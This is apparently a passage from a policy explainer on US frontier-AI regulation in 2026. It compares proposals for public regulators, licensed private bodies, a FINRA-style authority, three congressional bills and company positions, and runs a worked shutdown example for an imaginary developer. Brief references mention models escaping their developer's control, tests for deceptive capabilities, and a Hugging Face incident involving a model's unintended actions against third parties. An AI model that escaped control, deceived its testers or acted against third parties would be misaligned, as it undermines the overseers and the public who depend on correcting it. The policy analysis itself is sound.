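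|---|---|---|
| Changes between drafts | Duties and penalties shrink for the largest developers | Duties grow for small developers or open-weight models |
| Private requests to officials | Exemptions from rules that the company praises in public | Licences or fixed costs that rivals can't afford |
| Similar places with less lobbying | They adopt stricter rules | They adopt looser rules |
| Results of the rule | Accidents that the deleted duties would have prevented | Fewer new developers, and no fall in accidents |

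So far, the changes to the drafts support AI Now's view. California and New York both dropped proposed bans on unreasonably dangerous releases, and the federal review period shrank by two-thirds. Both state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. Sacks's charge is mostly a prediction about stricter laws that the United States does not have, so it could still prove correct.

This evidence supports the claim that rules became weaker, and companies clearly worked for that in several cases, but it doesn't establish that their efforts were the cause. Newsom may have acted on his experts' report, and Trump on his own dislike of regulation. Structural power would also leave little evidence, because a governor who worries about investment may act without hearing from any company.

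Companies' private requests would be the most revealing evidence, but they are the hardest to get. Lobbyists must list their subjects and the bodies they contacted on federal disclosure forms, but not the position they took or the wording they proposed. Anthropic's report of lobbying on "AI safety standards" would look the same whether the company had asked for stricter or looser standards. Publishing the edits that companies suggest to a draft would settle many of these arguments. For the May order, the public has only anonymous accounts of the calls and Musk's denial.

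## Who should be able to stop a model?

When the Commerce Department wanted two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, it used export law, because Congress had never created a power specifically for removing models. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three ways to create one, and several developers had published their own plans. Some people want a public regulator, and others want private regulators licensed by the government. Others think existing law is enough, and some fear the government more than they fear the companies.

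### A public regulator

The case for a regulator created by statute starts with people who have no say in how companies build a model.

1. A frontier model can seriously harm people who neither bought it nor used it.
2. Those people cannot protect themselves by switching supplier, and competition pushes developers to take more risk with strangers' safety than the strangers would accept.
3. In a democracy, voters should be able to remove whoever decides how much risk the public has to bear.

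The sponsors of the bills in Congress hold some version of this view, as does Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants AI laboratories to make decisions that serve the public interest. Hadfield calls the third premise the "democratic deficit". When governments leave the details to companies and industry-led standards bodies, private parties choose the acceptable level of risk. She thinks this matters less for food, where people understand the dangers, than for a new technology that could affect almost every economic activity.

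The best objection is that the agency would not know enough to use its power well. Hadfield herself describes a "technical deficit" alongside the democratic one, because no established science exists for measuring a model's risks or reliably removing them. Drug regulators can draw on biology and statistics, but an AI regulator without anything comparable might approve everything or block models more or less at random.

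Supporters of government authority can reply that an agency could pay outside experts to measure a model's risks and still decide for itself whether to accept those risks. But officials who cannot judge the experts' work will usually accept their recommendations, which leaves the experts with most of the real authority.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, drew a different lesson from the shortage of expertise. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that government should license several private bodies and let them compete.

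1. Most of the knowledge needed to judge frontier models is in private hands, and it goes out of date within months.
2. Private bodies can hire specialists and revise their methods faster than an agency can.
3. Nobody knows the best way to supervise a developer, so it is better to try several at once.
4. Government can keep the private bodies honest by licensing and overseeing them.

Ball estimated that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. If a rule to control that capability took two years to write, many more people would have the capability before the rule was finished.

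Ball's scheme is voluntary. A developer that joins must show a private body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it is protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it has wrongfully harmed) when a customer causes harm by misusing its model. Suppose a fraudster uses a model from Larkmoor, the imaginary developer, to empty pensioners' bank accounts. The pensioners could normally try to sue Larkmoor for negligence, but not if Larkmoor had joined the scheme and met the standard. The protection would not obviously cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer misused a model. The private body could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

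Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a stricter version called regulatory markets. Government would set the required outcomes, so elected officials would choose the level of risk. One outcome might be that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Licensed private regulators would turn these outcomes into tests and procedures, and each developer would have to satisfy the regulator it chose.

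A company that can choose its own assessor has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments. Anthropic's published policy framework suggests assigning assessors to companies at random, so that developers can't shop around.

Licensing helps less than it seems to, because disasters are rare. Suppose a careful private regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax one's have a 1% chance. After five years, the lax regulator still has a 95% chance (0.99^5) of having had no catastrophes. Government could not tell the two apart by their results and would have to examine their methods, which takes much the same expertise it lacked to begin with.

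### The laws that already exist

Ben Lorica, a data scientist who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, would by default rely on existing law, applied industry by industry. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he says he puts the odds of an AI catastrophe on the low side, which makes waiting seem less risky.

1. The law already forbids most of the harm that people could do with AI, and lets victims sue.
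2. Nobody yet knows which further rules would reduce the remaining risk.
3. Rules written too early are expensive, and legislatures seldom repeal them.

Lorica's example for the second premise is a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. He asks whether using a coding agent to speed up a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement, or whether letting the agent run the experiments and pick the best result would. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

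The events of 2026 count against this position. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a guaranteed way of shutting models down. In announcing it, the Office of Rep. Lieu complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The government intervened even though the law had been left alone, and it did so by stretching a statute written for something else. Learning afterwards which rule would have prevented a harm is also of little use if the harm is irreversible.

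Lorica would accept security requirements for training, compulsory reports of serious incidents and real access for independent evaluators, and he calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. He can concede all of this without giving up his position. The remaining disagreement is mostly about broad restrictions on developing models, which is a much narrower dispute than whether to regulate at all.

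### Fear of the state

The last position treats the power to stop a model as a danger in itself.

1. An official who can stop a model can use the threat to reward friends and punish critics.
2. Officials have recently used other powers in this way.
3. A government that controls AI could use it for surveillance or deny it to opponents, which may be harder to undo than a company's mistake.

People can support the second premise with Judge Lin's finding that officials punished Anthropic for criticising them, although the appeals court in Washington sided with the government in the parallel case. People with very different politics share the general worry. Ball cites Ted Cruz, Marc Andreessen and an academic critic of "AI capitalism" as opponents of concentrated control over the technology.

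Anthropic's own lobbying reflects the same fear. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

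Even then, Commerce could not act alone. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch" that has targeted it. He also thinks the bill would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, partly because it would bar state courts and legislatures from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change.

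Even if Congress refuses to create a power to stop models, officials can use other laws, such as the export law behind the June order. A statute that required the government to prove its case would be harder to abuse than that law. The counterargument is that a new power is safer only if it replaces the old ones, because otherwise it just adds to the powers officials already have. At least one bill in Congress tries to address this problem.

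### Models, uses or whole companies

Lawmakers also have to decide what such a law applies to. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares three possible targets: the model, its uses and the company that builds it.

Rules on how AI is used leave developers free to experiment, but they burden every business that adopts it. If a hospital has to file a risk assessment for each new tool, it may buy fewer tools, so the rules could still reduce developers' sales.

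Rules about models need a way to identify the dangerous ones, and legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly that measure can fail. In 2024, the year of California's SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by working through a problem for longer before replying. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations set as the bill's threshold.

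Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and a law has to specify whether that computation counts. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work is repeated. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. Lawmakers can settle each of these questions, but two states could settle them differently, and a company could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold.

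Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Its yearly spending on AI research or computing power might trigger the rules, which could then cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its security and its protection against sabotage by insiders. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change too fast for a rule about each one.

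Spending is also a proxy, and a rule based on it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly answer this objection by not wanting entity-based rules to be the only ones. They also leave open how strict the duties should be.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three federal proposals, mixes the two approaches. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, then adds heavier duties based on revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Rep. Obernolte's office presented tying duties to spending as a way to spare smaller innovators. But because a developer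 must meet both conditions, a company that had spent $3 billion but had almost no revenue would escape the heavier duties.

### An industry regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, so a member that dislikes a ruling cannot simply leave.

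FINRA's members pay for it, mainly through fees based on their income, staff and trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar an individual from the industry. It cannot send anyone to prison, but it can pass evidence to prosecutors. A firm that contests a charge gets a hearing, and can then appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

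Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. That plan led to the industry standards authority, which has been planned but not yet set up. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, considers the model reasonable but unfinished. It was written by three specialists, two of them former senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST.

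Funding is the obvious weakness. FINRA addresses it by requiring governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it, though the article warns that outside governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. The article proposes splitting the work, so that only neutral sources would fund defining "safe" and "tested", while the companies would pay for shared testing tools.

Secrecy is a harder problem for a body that examines frontier models than for one that examines brokers' accounts, because the models could be used as weapons. A body with early access to every American frontier model would be among the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. It would also need a guaranteed right to examine models. Developers now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

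Expulsion is also harder when a body has few members. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so expelling one barely affects investors. An AI body might have six large members, each paying about a sixth of the budget. Expelling one could cut off hospitals, banks and parts of the government from its models, and the member would know how reluctant the body was to do it.

The Constitution may also limit how much power Congress can give a private regulator. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that wanted to shut a developer out of the market might likewise have to wait for a public agency to agree.

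### Three proposals in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

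*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table's details of FRONTIER's orders come from the July version of the bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
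| Who decides | Commerce secretary, often after a private evaluator's warning | Commerce regulator, relying on private evaluators | Commerce secretary, relying on government evaluators inside the companies |
| At what point | During development, internal use or release, once a danger appears | Before release | Before internal use or release; emergency orders |
| By what standard | Imminent catastrophic risk | The conditions for a licence | Safety standards set by government; unacceptable danger |
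| What appeal | Fast hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | General administrative law, unless the act sets its own route | General administrative law, unless the act sets its own route |

FRONTIER is the least strict of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version requires the largest developers to hire a licensed private evaluator, which judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even if the evaluator finds that the risk outweighs the benefits, the secretary cannot issue an emergency order to stop the model unless the risk is also imminent.

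MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. If officials do nothing, a model stays off the market under MONITOR but stays on it under FRONTIER, which is the main practical difference between the two.

The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would cover much of what happened at Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

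Its weakness is the timetable. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer could release three new versions in that time.

### What the companies would give up

Dario Amodei's public proposals would take the most power from the companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported in July that Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Developers would still choose what to build and how to make it safe, but they would no longer have the final say on training or release.

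Anthropic's draft bill would require an agency to persuade a judge before it could stop a model, whereas the FAA can ground an airliner itself. A company spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's published framework, but the two documents give lawmakers different answers about what Anthropic would accept.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Constantin reported that Sam Altman, like Amodei and Hassabis, wanted a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' policy statements and found that OpenAI's agenda would make CAISI the government's main testing body but did not address whether CAISI could halt a release.

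On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define the limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Unlike most other proposals, the plan would restrain training, but the companies would set the limits themselves unless a government took over that power.

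Hassabis proposes that developers submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. The companies would fund the testing body and keep control of training and internal use.

Google's corporate policy paper is milder than Hassabis's plan. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, it would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body before releasing anything significantly more capable, and the government would have no general discretion to block releases. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release because he thinks even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. He would instead lend the government partly trained models and technical staff,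 and leave the release decision to the company.

### One disputed flaw

Suppose Larkmoor releases its model on 1 March 2027, and on 1 June a researcher finds a way to make it write working attacks on hospital software. The regulator considers this serious, but Larkmoor replies that the attacks work only on old systems and that three rival models can write them too. Commerce and Anthropic had much the same argument in June 2026.

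| Design | First step | Earliest the model could go offline | While the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order, as in 2026 | Commerce sends a letter | The same day | Model stays off |
| FRONTIER, July version | Evaluator warns Commerce within 72 hours, or Commerce acts alone | Within days | Off for up to 45 days, then up to 90 more |
| MONITOR | Regulator moves against the licence | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Depends on whether it is an emergency |
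| SAFE AI draft | Secretary issues an emergency order | Within days | Model stays off |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator warns Commerce, which goes to court | Probably weeks | Model stays on until a judge rules |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Body brings a disciplinary case | Months or longer, without a special emergency power | Model stays on |
| Ball's private bodies | Private body threatens to withdraw its approval | Whenever Larkmoor chooses | Model stays on |
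| Existing law | A state or a victim sues | Weeks, if a judge grants an urgent order | Model stays on |

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the evaluator might report on 4 June and the secretary might issue a provisional order that day. Larkmoor would normally get notice and a chance to fix the flaw first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so Larkmoor could be offline for 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding. Larkmoor could demand a fast hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. If it ignored the order, it would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

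For weapons, that version defines catastrophic risk as help that is "not otherwise publicly available". If three rivals sell the same help, Larkmoor could cite the statute to argue that its own model adds nothing. Anthropic, by contrast, had no published standard to rely on in June 2026. The July version would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still name a different ground, as Lutnick did when he cited a rule about military intelligence.

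A licence under MONITOR would matter most before 1 March, while the regulator could still refuse approval. Once Larkmoor had its licence, general American law would normally entitle it to written notice and a chance to comply before an agency revoked it, except where public safety required faster action. If the repaired model needed a new approval, waiting for it could also delay the fix.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI draft on 1 January 2027, the secretary could halt Larkmoor's model in June, but most of the other measures would not start until July 2028. Until then, the secretary would have an emergency power but no finished standard for using it, which is close to the position Lutnick was in.

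In Ball's scheme, nobody would switch the model off against Larkmoor's will. The private body could withdraw its approval, and Larkmoor would presumably lose its protection from lawsuits over what customers did next. If hospitals were likely to sue, that might give Larkmoor a strong incentive to switch the model off. Larkmoor could also look for another private body that took its side.

How fast a regulator should act depends on the price of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the flaw is serious, H the extra harm per day from leaving a seriously flawed model online, and C the daily cost of switching off a model that was safe. Stopping the model is the better bet when

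pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H).

If H is $180 million and C is $20 million, the regulator should stop the model as soon as it is more than 10% sure. That supports acting on preliminary evidence. But if the regulator is wrong, a 45-day stop costs $900 million, which supports a short deadline and a quick hearing. Anthropic's draft directs the court to consider C, the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Critics noticed that it does not direct the court to consider H, the harm of leaving the model online.

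Larkmoor's point about its rivals changes the calculation more than its point about old software does. If attackers can get the same help from three other models, switching off Larkmoor's prevents very little. With H at $2 million, the regulator would need to be 91% sure. To estimate H, it would also have to test the rival models. Of the designs in the table, only those that give one body access to every developer's models would let it do so within days.
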